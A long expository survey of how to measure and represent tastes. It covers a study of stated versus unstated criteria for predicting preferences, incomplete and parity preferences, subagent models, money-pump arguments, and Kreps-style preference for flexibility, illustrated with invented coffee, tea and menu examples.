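Spangher and colleagues searched for criteria with four automated methods. One shows a language model some texts with their outcomes and asks it what might explain the differences in outcome. Another trains a network to find recurring patterns in the texts, keeps the patterns that best predict the outcome and asks a language model to name them. For stories, AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144 and was levelling off at about 0.668.

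To estimate the value of criteria they had not found, they borrowed a method from ecology. If most of the animals in a biologist's latest catch belong to known species, few common species are probably left to discover. Here the criteria are the species. Let G be the improvement in AUC from the search, and let μ be the fraction of proposals in the final round that nobody had made before. The estimated limit on the missing value is:

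missing value ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

For stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the limit is 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633, or about 0.009. This would bring the stated criteria only to 0.674.

The formula assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first. Spangher and colleagues tested it by cutting off seven searches at earlier rounds and checking whether the later gains stayed within the limit. They report in the main text that the limit held at all 30 cut-off points, but in the appendix that it held at only 18. Most failures came early in a search, and from the third round onwards the limit held at 13 of 16 points.

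The formula did less well in a more direct test, in which the researchers ran three published criterion-finding methods separately and added the resulting criteria to their own list. On 10 of 13 tasks, the gain was larger than the formula allowed. For stories, the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.703, about four times the supposed limit on the gain.

Spangher and colleagues responded by including the outside criteria in their best estimate of how well words can capture a preference. For stories, this estimate is 0.712, which cuts the gap from 0.127 to 0.080 and raises the stated share from 57% to 73%. Averaged over the 13 tasks, the unstated share falls from 38% to 21%. Almost no gap remains on two tasks, the BBC's most-read articles and whether a public comment led to a rule change. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, so a good editor might narrow the gap further.

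### Removing cues that aren't taste

The full model could also predict well by relying on coincidences in the data. If popular jokes happened to come from particular years, for example, it could learn to recognise the year. Spangher and colleagues looked for such cues in three ways. They scrambled the words of each text, since a criterion like "misdirection" should no longer predict upvotes for a scrambled joke. If it still does, it must be responding to something like vocabulary or length. They also compared texts that were alike on a suspected cue, for instance by checking whether a criterion still worked among stories of similar length. Finally, they asked a language model whether each feature reflected the quality of the work or the circumstances in which it was posted and collected.

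They then removed the cues. When a cue was common, they compared texts only within groups that shared it. They deleted simple cues, such as signatures and web links, from the texts. For the rest, they subtracted from each model's score whatever the cues could predict.

After this subtraction for 70 cues, the full model's AUC for stories fell from 0.792 to 0.737, which is above the 0.665 for the original criteria but only 0.025 above the best estimate of 0.712. On this harshest comparison, stated criteria capture about 89% of the predictable preference for stories.

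The cleaned full model beat the stated criteria on only 3 of 13 tasks: story upvotes, citations of academic papers, and whether a government agency agreed with a public comment, though the last result was too close to be conclusive. Spangher and colleagues say the subtraction is deliberately too severe. A longer story may be better partly because it is longer, and removing everything related to length removes that quality too. They regard the other ten tasks as uninformative and prefer to test how much the full model adds to the criteria and the cues combined. For stories, the full model added 0.099.

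Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the size of the gap depend on what counts as taste. A preference for long stories is very easy to state, and it belongs in a model of what readers like if they have that preference, but not if long stories get more votes only because the forum displays them more prominently. We can't tell which is true from the votes alone.

### Other explanations for the gap

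Perhaps the criteria were good but the language model applying them was not. The main judge was Gemma-4-31B, an open model. Spangher and colleagues estimate that ideal instructions would add at most 0.05 to the AUC and an ideal judge at most 0.031. Their results for jokes give some reason to doubt that a better judge would add so little. With the same criteria and instructions, three smaller judges reached between 0.68 and 0.70 while Gemma reached 0.75, so a model stronger than Gemma might close more of the gap. The researchers also say that what can be articulated depends on who is reading the criteria.

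The full model is using something in the stories that the stated criteria don't measure. The gap doesn't seem to come from combining the criteria badly, because replacing the model that combines them with decision trees, neural networks and other methods made no difference. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the full model's scores from the criteria, but the reconstruction had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with the real scores. For stories, adding the part of the scores they could not reconstruct to the criteria raised AUC from 0.665 to 0.773, which closes 85% of the original gap.

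The gap does not seem to come from the base model having been trained on the same texts, although its training data included much of the internet. On the five tasks with enough recent texts to check, the gap was about the same for texts from before and after the training cutoff. The gap also does not seem to come from mixing genres with different standards, since fitting separate criteria models to different kinds of story left it almost unchanged.

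### Differences between fields and judges

The table shows selected tasks, using Spangher and colleagues' own criteria before they added those from other methods. The last column is the stated criteria's gain over chance divided by the full model's gain over chance.

| What the model predicts | Who decides | Programs | Stated criteria | Full model | Share stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | Crowd | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
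| Citations of a paper | Crowd | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Votes for a mathematics answer | Crowd | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Joke upvotes | Crowd | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Accepted coding answer | Gatekeeper | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Place on a news homepage | Expert | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Place on a list of best very short stories | Expert | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | 100% |

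Criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These figures cover whole fields, and individual tasks can fall lower, as the mathematics votes do. Even in mathematics, being correct was not enough for an answer to be preferred. Automatic checks of correctness predicted which answer the asker would accept with an AUC of at most 0.55, while criteria such as a brief, clear argument reached about 0.65.

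Criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes, although programs captured much less. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. The best criteria included misdirection followed by a reveal, which is a standard account of how jokes work, and "virality/shareability". The second counts as articulation only on a generous reading, because asking a language model whether people will share a joke is close to asking whether they will upvote it, and the criterion would give a comedian little useful advice.

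Experts who picked a few winners had the most articulable preferences, and crowds had the least. Within peer review, criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference when experts selected papers for special recognition, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Spangher and colleagues suggest that experts have to defend their choices and so favour criteria they can state. Experts' choices were also harder to predict by any method. For the list of very short stories, the 100% means only that the full model, scoring 0.593, predicted no better than the criteria did.

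Across 28 tasks, the gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision (rank correlation 0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by belonging to a group whose standards change too often for anyone to write them down. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In a related search, they tested about forty properties that might explain the gaps, and they warn that no single result would survive a correction for so many tests.

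They also asked two people to read texts that scored highly under the full model but not under the criteria. The readers noticed clear writing, twists and novelty, which are easy to name, yet no attempt to name what the criteria had missed closed more than 0.025 of the gap. Having a name for a quality is evidently not enough to recognise it. Judging whether a story is novel, for example, requires knowing what other people have been writing, and the full model had been given thousands of stories from the same forum.

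### What is lost by selecting on stated criteria

A modeller might accept a somewhat worse AUC to get criteria that people can read and correct. To measure how this affects choices, Spangher and colleagues took cases where people had chosen among several texts, such as stories written for the same prompt. They compared how often the top choices of the full model and the criteria-based model were ones that people had chosen. The full model did better on 13 of 16 tasks, by 6 percentage points for story upvotes and 17 for citations. When the two models disagreed about which paper would be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other.

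They then had language models write 18 responses to each prompt and mixed in real human ones. On average, the full model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking. The criteria's top-ranked response was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking, where a random pick would average the 50th. Choosing by the stated criteria therefore lost more of the unstated preference than choosing by the full model lost of the stated one.

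For a prompt about a necromancer, the response ranked highest by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with plenty of escalation and a payoff. The response ranked highest by the full model was a first-person account with no dialogue and a distinctive voice. Each response came about tenth out of 22 in the other ranking.

Spangher and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. The asymmetry is partly built in, because the full model can take account of the stated criteria, while a score based only on those criteria misses whatever they leave out. Nobody rated the generated texts, so the experiment does not show which favourites readers would have liked more. The researchers also did not train a writing model on either score, which would be a stronger test of what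 happens when a system optimises for a rubric.

### From a crowd's taste to one person's

The full model does not capture everything people agree on. For academic papers, the average recommendation of half the reviewers predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model. On two other tasks, the full model was still improving as it got more data. The researchers trained it only once for most tasks, so small gaps may not be reliable. The outcomes are also imperfect signs of liking, since people cite papers for many reasons besides admiring them.

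The whole dataset is text, and nearly all of it records one outcome for each item. Spangher and colleagues had ratings from individual people only for peer review. They write preference as a sum of what programs can check, what words can state, what only the full model learns, and a leftover that they label noise and personal preference. Ann's private taste would go into that leftover, along with her slips and passing moods. A large articulability gap therefore means that a group shares a taste its members can't fully state. It doesn't measure how much of a private taste one person could explain.

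Some private taste can clearly be put into words, such as the leaning towards figurative or abstract art in Higashi's data. But Spangher and colleagues' comparison would be hard to repeat for one person, because they trained on up to 76,867 stories and nobody will rate that many songs. With only a few dozen ratings, a short list of stated criteria might predict Ann's taste better than a model trained from scratch, even if the list leaves out most of what she loves about the songs.

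## Choosing between one ranking, an incomplete ranking and several rankings

An analyst who has measured a taste still has to choose a mathematical form for it. The usual form is a single utility function, which ranks every pair of options. One alternative leaves some pairs unranked, and another describes the person as a group of agents, each with its own ranking. The choice matters because someone with no settled preference between two drinks can make the same purchases as someone who likes them equally, and a utility function with a noise term may fit both people's choices.

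### One utility function, over options or over their properties

A utility function that gives each drink its own number doesn't help evaluate a drink the person has never ordered. An analyst who instead gives numbers to properties such as bitterness can use them to evaluate new drinks.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, build preferences out of properties in a way that also lets the preferences change. They assume that a person attends to only some properties of the options at any one time. They call these properties "motivationally salient" and write M for the set of them. What stays fixed is her *weighing relation*, a ranking of combinations of properties:

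x ≽ y in state M exactly when {properties in M that x has} ranks at least as high as {properties in M that y has}

In their example, an agent choosing a cake ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. When both properties are salient, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy, but when only sweetness is salient, she prefers the sweet one. The same weighing relation gives four different rankings of the cakes, depending on which properties are salient. An analyst who sees only her purchases would put these switches into the noise term, though knowing that she had just come from the doctor might have helped predict some of them.

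The person doesn't need to be able to report her weighing relation, which can be just a disposition to choose in certain ways. The model therefore suits tacit preferences, although the analyst still has to find the right properties.

Dietrich and List call a weighing relation separable if adding the same property to two options never reverses the preference between them. This special case is convenient, but flavours often break the condition, since someone may prefer plain coffee to plain tea but prefer tea with lemon to coffee with lemon. The general model allows for this because it ranks whole combinations, but the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no property, so three properties give 8 combinations and ten give 1,024.

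### How finely to describe the options

Changes in salience can explain the circular preference among three boxes of Christmas ornaments. Suppose only the red balls are salient when an agent compares boxes 1 and 2, only the green balls when she compares boxes 2 and 3, and only the blue balls when she compares boxes 3 and 1. Each time, she picks the box whose salient ball is prettier. A weighing relation that ranks a pretty ball above a plain one produces all three choices.

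This repair is suspiciously easy, because the analyst could have named other salient properties afterwards if she had chosen differently. Finer descriptions of the options carry the same risk. In the invented café record of 73 coffees and 27 teas, an analyst could treat each morning's coffee as a separate option. No two choices would then conflict, and the model would need no noise term. But it would predict nothing about the next morning, because she has never chosen between that morning's coffee and that morning's tea.

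Dietrich and List answer the charge of emptiness by asking the analyst for three hypotheses: which sets of properties can be salient, which observable circumstances make them salient, and how the person weighs the combinations. Together these predict a choice in every circumstance, but even one can make the model testable. For example, if at most three properties are ever salient at once, she can sort the options into at most eight levels of liking, so a ninth would refute the model. For the ornaments, an analyst might suppose that she notices only the biggest difference between two boxes. The circle should then disappear once someone points out all three balls to her.

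Dietrich and List doubt that a defender of fixed preferences can always describe the options finely enough to make every change of preference a response to new information. The person would need to have assigned probabilities to outcomes she had never thought of, and learning can't easily explain why someone switches back and forth between preferences. They describe a man fighting an addiction to alcohol who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside. He expects his preference to change, but not because he will learn anything about wine.

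They find it more promising to separate the analyst's list of options from the person's own. Someone who thinks a café latte and a flat white are the same drink will be indifferent between them. If she later notices a difference, she may start to prefer one without any change in her underlying taste. A reasonable working rule is to split an option in two only when the analyst can observe how the two versions differ and the split improves predictions of new choices.

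### When neither option is better and they are not equally good

A single utility function must either rank two options or declare a tie. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some pairs fit neither description. Chang, in *Hard Choices*, gives the example of someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and makes three judgments:

1. Neither the sorbet nor the pie tastes better to her.
2. The pie tastes better with whipped cream than without.
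3. The pie with whipped cream does not taste better to her than the sorbet.

The pie with cream is tastier than the plain pie but not tastier than the sorbet. If the sorbet and the plain pie were equally tasty, anything tastier than the plain pie would also be tastier than the sorbet. The sorbet and the plain pie are therefore not equally tasty. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. It also applies to a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, if a slightly more fragrant tea is better than the first tea but not better than the coffee.

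One objection is that one of the desserts really is tastier to her, but she can't tell which. Chang replies that people have authority about how something tastes to them right now, within a margin of error. If the improvement from the cream falls within that margin, the cook can add a second dollop and a pinch of cinnamon until the pie is definitely improved. Chang also cites Messerli and Reuter (2016) as evidence that people make judgments of this kind.

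Chang concludes that the two desserts are "on a par". *The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) presents parity as a fourth way two things can compare, besides better, worse and equally good. Her argument works by elimination, as she explains in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, so it is only as strong as her grounds for rejecting each rival. One rival view is that the desserts can't be compared at all. Another, which John Broome defends, is that it is indeterminate which is better. Chang objects that indeterminacy would make it rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, which misses what is hard about a hard choice. That objection has some force for a choice of career, but much less for a choice of dessert, where picking arbitrarily seems sensible.

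A modeller doesn't have to settle this dispute, because all three views can use the same mathematics. It matters more whether further thought or experience would produce a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incompleteness that can be resolved in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. Someone who hasn't yet tasted the tea may have the first kind. If so, she is uncertain about her own taste, and a model with probabilities would describe her better than one with a permanent gap. Many gaps never need filling. A person who knows which of five drinks she likes best can order it without ranking the other four.

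### A set of utilities that must agree

An incomplete preference can be represented by several utility functions instead of one. Option x is at least as good as option y only if every function in the set gives x at least as high a number:

x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in the set

A set of functions u can represent an incomplete ranking. Option x is preferred to option y if every function gives x at least as high a number as y and at least one gives x a strictly higher number. If some functions give x the higher number and others give y the higher number, the pair is unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved that a preference over gambles has this form, with expected utilities in place of u, if it satisfies the usual axioms other than completeness.

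Suppose two invented utilities describe a drinker's taste. The first might reflect how well a drink wakes her up and the second how well it soothes her, though she need not be able to name either.

| Drink | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 3 | 1 |
| Tea | 1 | 3 |
| Better tea | 1.2 | 3.1 |

The better tea scores higher than the ordinary tea on both utilities, so she prefers it. Coffee scores higher than both teas on the first utility and lower on the second, so it is unranked against either. This is the pattern in Chang's argument. A single utility function can't produce it by treating unranked pairs as ties, because coffee would need the same number as both teas, while the better tea needs a higher number than the ordinary one.

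Improving one option slightly can therefore distinguish indecision from indifference. Leonard Savage used small improvements as a behavioural test in 1954, and Eliaz and Ok (2006) worked out what the distinction implies for choices from menus. Someone who would accept either coffee or tea may be indifferent or undecided. If the café adds a slightly better tea to the menu, she will no longer accept the ordinary tea in either case, but she will still accept the coffee only if she was undecided.

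The same idea explains Wedgwood's case of the army and the church. The person ranks the better-paid army career above the plain one but not above the church, so only the plain one is ruled out. The person doesn't need to have started ranking the church above the plain army career.

This explanation uses the rule that an option is acceptable unless something else on the menu beats it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also gives a stricter rule, under which an acceptable option must score highest on at least one utility. The two rules differ over compromises, such as a drink with utilities of 2.5 and 2.5. It is acceptable under the first rule, because neither coffee nor tea beats it on both utilities, but not under the second, even though a drinker who cared equally about both qualities would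 like it best.

Requiring agreement can also leave too much unranked. A superb tea with utilities of 2.9 and 10 would not beat the coffee, because its first utility is slightly lower. The analyst can avoid this by building the set from weighted averages of the two utilities, with a weight of 40% to 60% on the first. The superb tea then beats the coffee under every weight, while the merely better tea remains unranked against the coffee. Narrowing the range to a single weight produces an ordinary utility function again.

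### Telling an incomplete preference from noise

The Bradley-Terry model ranks every pair of options, but its predictions can be hard to distinguish from those of a model with unranked pairs. If one of two equally valued drinks improves by 0.1 and the noise scale is 1, the predicted rate of choosing it rises from 50% to about 52.5%. A drinker who couldn't rank the two and tossed a coin would still choose it 50% of the time. In 100 choices, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 5 percentage points. An analyst would need roughly 3,100 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

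Undecided people may not toss a coin. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that someone choosing between incomparable options averages her utilities, with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. If we assume for simplicity that every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the drinker picks the better tea over the coffee whenever the weight on the first utility is below 2.1/3.9, or 53.8% of the time. For comparison, a Bradley-Terry model can use the equally weighted averages (2 for coffee, 2 for tea and 2.15 for the better tea) and a noise scale of 1.

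| Choice | Bradley-Terry model | Two utilities with a varying weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tea over coffee | 50% | 50% |
| Better tea over coffee | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Better tea over tea | 53.7% | 100% |

Comparing either tea with coffee could not separate the two models in any realistic experiment. Twenty choices between the two teas would be enough, since the better tea should win about 11 times under the Bradley-Terry model and all 20 times under the other. Changing the noise scale doesn't fix the Bradley-Terry model, because a scale small enough for the better tea to beat the ordinary tea almost every time would also make it beat the coffee almost every time.

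Benavoli and colleagues derive a more general version of this result for weights that vary only slightly around an intended value. From outside, such a person's choices look noisy, and the noise for each pair is proportional to the difference between the changes in the two utilities. Between coffee and tea, the first utility changes by 2 and the second by −2, a difference of 4. Between the two teas, the changes are 0.2 and 0.1, a difference of 0.1, so the noise is 40 times as large for coffee against tea.

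These tests are evidence against noise that affects each drink independently, but not against every random model. A temporary craving for tea might raise the value of both teas together, which would leave the better one ahead every time. The varying weight is itself a random model of this kind. If the only data are forced choices, the analyst can't tell whether the drinker had no preference and chose by an arbitrary weight, or had a definite preference that changed from day to day.

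A person who can't tell similar options apart can also appear to have incomplete preferences. Benavoli and colleagues describe a chooser who has one utility function but reports a preference only when the difference in utility exceeds a threshold. If the coffee's utility lies between those of the two teas, she might notice that the better tea beats the ordinary one but notice no difference between the coffee and either tea. This can happen only if the teas are at most two thresholds apart. If they are further apart and the coffee is still unranked against both, that would suggest she has two utility functions rather than trouble telling the drinks apart.

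*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reports that Deparis and colleagues, instead of forcing a choice, let people say that two options were incomparable. Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed counting a pair as incomparable if someone will pay a small price to postpone the decision. In a model with a single ranking and noise, a person facing a near-tie has little reason to pay, because she loses almost nothing by picking either option. But she might also pay because she expects to find out which one she likes, and people who say "incomparable" may only want to avoid the effort of deciding. Either method would work better if the experimenter also clearly improved one option, since that should break a near-tie.

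Cailloux and Destercke put more weight on experiments where the way of asking changes the answer. In one, researchers described two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose between them, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up in only 12% of cases.

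Cailloux and Destercke argue that a real preference should survive such a change, and that many of these people therefore had none. Two other explanations would also fit the results, and neither requires an incomplete preference. Choosing might be noisier than filling in a figure, which would pull the rate from 12% towards 50% without changing the systematic utilities. Alternatively, a structured model could have people care more about pollution when they choose, as the original researchers had predicted. Preferences about a clean beach are also not much like a taste for coffee.

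Benavoli and colleagues conclude from their result about forced choices that people who give feedback to AI should be able to report that two options are incomparable. Developers of language models usually ask people which of two answers is better, without allowing that reply. A person with two conflicting standards will then seem to make mistakes. In their mathematical model, an AI assistant can act at once or leave the decision to a human. If it is certain of the human's utilities and treats her as prone to error, leaving the decision to her is never best. Their argument is weaker for an assistant that is uncertain about the utilities, since deferring can still be best. It also depends on treating every departure from the person's usual weighting as an error, when she may only have been picking between options that she doesn't rank.

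### Several agents in one person

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, interprets incomplete preferences differently. He imagines an agent that has either a pepperoni or a mushroom pizza and keeps it when offered the other. An indifferent agent would accept either swap if it were free. The agent that refuses both swaps behaves like a committee of two members, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms, in which each can veto any change.

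Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preference that contains no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preference. It is finite if the number of options is finite, and for the coffee drinker it is two. The mathematics is the same as for a set of utilities that must agree, but the committee adds the rule that she keeps whatever she already has when two options are unranked.

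An experimenter could test that rule by handing out coffees and teas at random and then offering to swap them. If people have a single ranking with the two drinks tied, noise should lead about half of them to swap. If each person instead acts like a committee, they should nearly always keep their drink. People might also keep their drinks out of laziness, but offering them a few cents to swap should overcome that, while it would not satisfy a committee member who loses a lot by the swap.

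The committee is less useful at the café counter, where the customer isn't holding a drink yet. The analyst has to add a rule for choosing, such as tossing a coin or having the members take turns, and most of the predictions then come from that rule.

Wentworth also uses committees for preferences that depend on what came before. His example is someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He splits New York into two states, one for each route. This is the same as describing options more finely, and it carries the same risk of fitting any behaviour.

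He suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee in most situations. The mathematics alone doesn't support this, because any preference without cycles over a finite set of options has a committee that represents it, whether or not anything in the person's head corresponds to the members.

### Money pumps against incomplete preferences

A circular preference can cost its holder money, and a similar argument applies to incomplete preferences. Suppose the drinker has the better tea and a dealer offers her coffee for it. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. The dealer then offers her the ordinary tea for the coffee, and she may accept again. She ends up with a drink she likes less than the one she started with. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this type to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness.

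Wentworth's committee avoids this trap because one of its members vetoes the first swap. But the veto can also make her miss an improvement. Suppose she starts with the ordinary tea, and the dealer first offers to swap it for coffee and would then swap the coffee for the better tea. The committee refuses the coffee, so she never gets the better tea, which both members prefer to the ordinary one.

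A colleague later persuaded Wentworth that this is a serious problem. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he then co-wrote, argues that the members would do better by signing a contract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts with tea on 100 days and can swap it for coffee, and starts with coffee on another 100 days and can swap it for the better tea. Under the veto, she refuses every swap and drinks 100 teas and 100 coffees. Under the contract, each member gives up its veto on half of the days. Fifty teas become coffees and fifty coffees become better teas, so she drinks 50 teas, 100 coffees and 50 better teas. Both members gain, because she drinks as many coffees as before and 50 better teas in place of 50 ordinary ones.

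The argument applies whenever one option beats another and a third is unranked against both, as in Chang's small-improvement argument. Without that pattern, a single utility function with ties can represent the preference. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that an agent with an incomplete preference has an incentive to complete it. The post acknowledges some gaps in the argument. The members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, and they might disagree about which offers are likely.

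In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) rejects the claim that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid such losses. The standard expected utility theorem takes completeness as an axiom, so it can't show that an agent without complete preferences will lose out. Thornley also proposes a policy that blocks the first trap, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the drinker has given up the better tea for coffee, she refuses to swap the coffee for the ordinary tea.

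Thornley's rule for the second trap compares whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out any sequence if another available one ends at least as well on every utility and better on one, then picks freely from the rest. A drinker who knows that the better tea is coming would rule out keeping the ordinary tea. She would take the coffee, then either keep it or trade it for the better tea. If she doesn't know what is coming, she may miss out, but only in the way that someone misses out by not buying a winning lottery ticket.

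This seems a good answer for an agent that can plan ahead. It is less convincing for a short-sighted agent whose designer knows which offers are likely, since the designer could still gain by completing the agent's preferences in advance. Neither argument is evidence about what people's tastes are like, because coffee drinkers rarely face offers like the dealer's.

Thornley's policy can make choices hard for an analyst to interpret. A drinker who follows it may swap coffee for tea on a day when she started with coffee, but refuse the same swap on a day when she gave up a better tea to get the coffee. If the analyst records only the last offer and her answer, her choices will look like noise even though they follow a consistent rule.

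## Representing tastes the agent does not yet know

The utility functions and committees described so far represent tastes that a person already has when she chooses. People also have to plan around tastes they don't yet know. Someone booking a restaurant for next month doesn't know what she will feel like eating that evening, but she will find out then, whatever she books. A traveller looking at an unfamiliar fruit doesn't know whether she would like it, and she will find out only if she eats it.

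### Choosing a menu before the craving arrives

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, models the diner's problem by changing what she ranks. She ranks menus instead of dishes, knowing that she will later pick one dish from the menu she has chosen. Her ranking has to meet three conditions:

- She can compare any two menus, and her ranking is transitive.
- A menu is never worse than a smaller menu it contains.
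- If adding salad to a menu doesn't improve it, adding salad to a longer version of that menu doesn't improve it either.

If there are finitely many dishes, anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she had in mind a list of tastes she might turn out to have. Each taste on the list is a *subjective state*. The analyst doesn't have to observe these states, because they come out of her ranking of menus. The value of a menu is

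V(menu) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

where the sum runs over the states s and the maximum over the dishes x on the menu. Here p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(x, s) is how much she would like dish x in that state. In each state she gets her favourite among the dishes available, and the formula averages over the states.

Suppose the diner expects one of two equally likely cravings. The figures are invented, with utility measured in dollars.

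| Dish | Value if she craves curry | Value if she craves soup |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 3 | 0 |
| Soup | 0 | 3 |

A restaurant that serves only curry or only soup is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 to her. A restaurant that serves both is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 3 = 3, because she will get what she craves either way. She would therefore pay up to 1.5 to keep both dishes available. If she knew which dish she would crave, the other would be worth nothing to her.

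Another diner likes the two dishes equally every evening, at 1.5 each, and tosses a coin to choose. Over 100 evenings, each diner orders about 50 curries and 50 soups. But the coin-tosser values a menu with only curry, a menu with only soup and a menu with both at 1.5 each, so she would pay nothing for the longer menu. Paying for flexibility is evidence that a person expects her tastes to vary, and her orders alone can't provide that evidence.

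Paying for the longer menu isn't conclusive evidence that she is unsure of her future tastes. She might pay because she expects to read a review of the soup before the evening, or because she can't rank the dishes and wants to put off the decision. Whether the Bradley-Terry model also gives the longer menu extra value depends on what its noise term stands for.

### What choices among menus leave open

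Kreps's conditions guarantee that some list of states fits the diner's ranking, but many different lists may fit it equally well. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give an example with three options, which could be curry, soup and salad. The diner simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Two lists of three equally likely states explain this:

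| Dish | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Soup | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Salad | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

On the first list, she has one favourite in each state and is indifferent between the other two dishes, while on the second she is never indifferent between two dishes in the same state. Adding up the best value in each state gives 4, 5 and 6 for menus of one, two and three dishes on the first list, and 3, 5 and 6 on the second. On both lists, longer menus score higher and menus of equal length tie, so her choices between menus of these dishes could not show which list is hers.

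Dekel and colleagues solve this by allowing lotteries on the menu. Suppose one menu offers curry or a coin toss between soup and salad, and a second menu adds a coin toss between curry and soup. Under the first list, both menus are worth 5, because the extra toss is never strictly the best choice. Under the second list, the extra toss is the best choice in the middle state and raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5. The first list therefore cannot describe a diner who would pay for the extra toss.

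Dekel and colleagues prove that if each possible taste ranks lotteries by expected utility, a person's choices among menus of lotteries uniquely determine her set of possible tastes. The analyst can then compare people. If Ann values every extra option that Ben values, all of Ben's possible tastes are also among Ann's. They admit that menus of lotteries are artificial for food, but point out that a dish on a menu is already something of a gamble on spices, temperature and texture.

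The probabilities remain undetermined, as *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) shows by rescaling. Suppose the diner thinks there is a 25% chance of a curry craving, which would make curry worth 6, and a 75% chance of a soup craving, which would make soup worth 2. Curry alone is still worth 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, soup alone 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and both together 3. Even with lotteries, a rare, intense craving can't be distinguished from a common, mild one, because only the product of probability and strength enters the value of a menu.

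Dekel and colleagues sketch one remedy, which is to assume that money is worth the same to her whatever she craves. The analyst could then ask what she would pay today for a 10-cent discount on soup. The discount helps her only on evenings when she orders soup, so it is worth 5 cents if she gives the soup craving a 50% chance and 7.5 cents if she gives it 75%.

Sadowski's remedy uses an observable condition that affects the agent's cravings. If the agent thinks she is more likely to crave soup on cold days, the analyst can offer her a better menu on cold days in exchange for a worse one on warm days, and work out her probabilities from the trades she accepts. This requires at least as many kinds of day as there are possible tastes, and the odds of having each taste must differ enough from one kind of day to another.

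### Comparing the menu she chose with what she ate

An analyst who can watch the diner's later orders has a more direct source for the probabilities. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine her ranking of menus with the rates at which she eventually picks each option. Two conditions connect them:

- If adding a dish makes a menu strictly better, she must sometimes choose that dish from it.
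- If she sometimes chooses a dish, and would still sometimes choose it after any small enough change to the options, then adding it must make the menu strictly better.

The second condition includes small changes to rule out ties. Once the soup gets slightly better, the coin-tosser stops ordering curry, but the diner with cravings still orders it whenever she craves it.

Ahn and Sarver prove that the two conditions both hold exactly when one list of tastes, with one set of probabilities, explains both the menus she picks and the dishes she orders. The order rates give the probabilities, and the value of the menus then gives the strength of each craving. If she orders curry half the time, the cravings are equally likely and equally strong, but if she orders it a quarter of the time, the curry craving is rarer and three times as strong as the other. A restaurant thinking of dropping curry therefore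 can't tell from order rates alone how much its customers would lose.

The method can also detect a taste the diner did not anticipate. Suppose she would pay nothing to have salad on the menu but orders it on 20 evenings out of 100, even when the other dishes are slightly improved. If the first condition still holds, Ahn and Sarver can represent her as having overlooked the salad craving while correctly judging the relative odds of the other two cravings. Her orders show that the overlooked craving has a 20% chance, but there is no earlier payment from which to calculate its strength.

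This test doesn't distinguish slips from overlooked cravings, because Ahn and Sarver's model treats every order as the best choice for some taste. If the diner ticks the wrong box on 20 evenings, she will also order salads that she wouldn't have paid to keep on the menu, and small improvements to the other dishes won't stop her. Asking her whether she enjoyed the salad would help. Ahn and Sarver also note that a person should learn about a craving once she has had it. Her ranking of menus may then change before the analyst has finished recording it.

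Conversely, some people may pay to keep options they never choose, which Ahn and Sarver interpret as valuing freedom of choice for its own sake.

### Learning a taste by trying things

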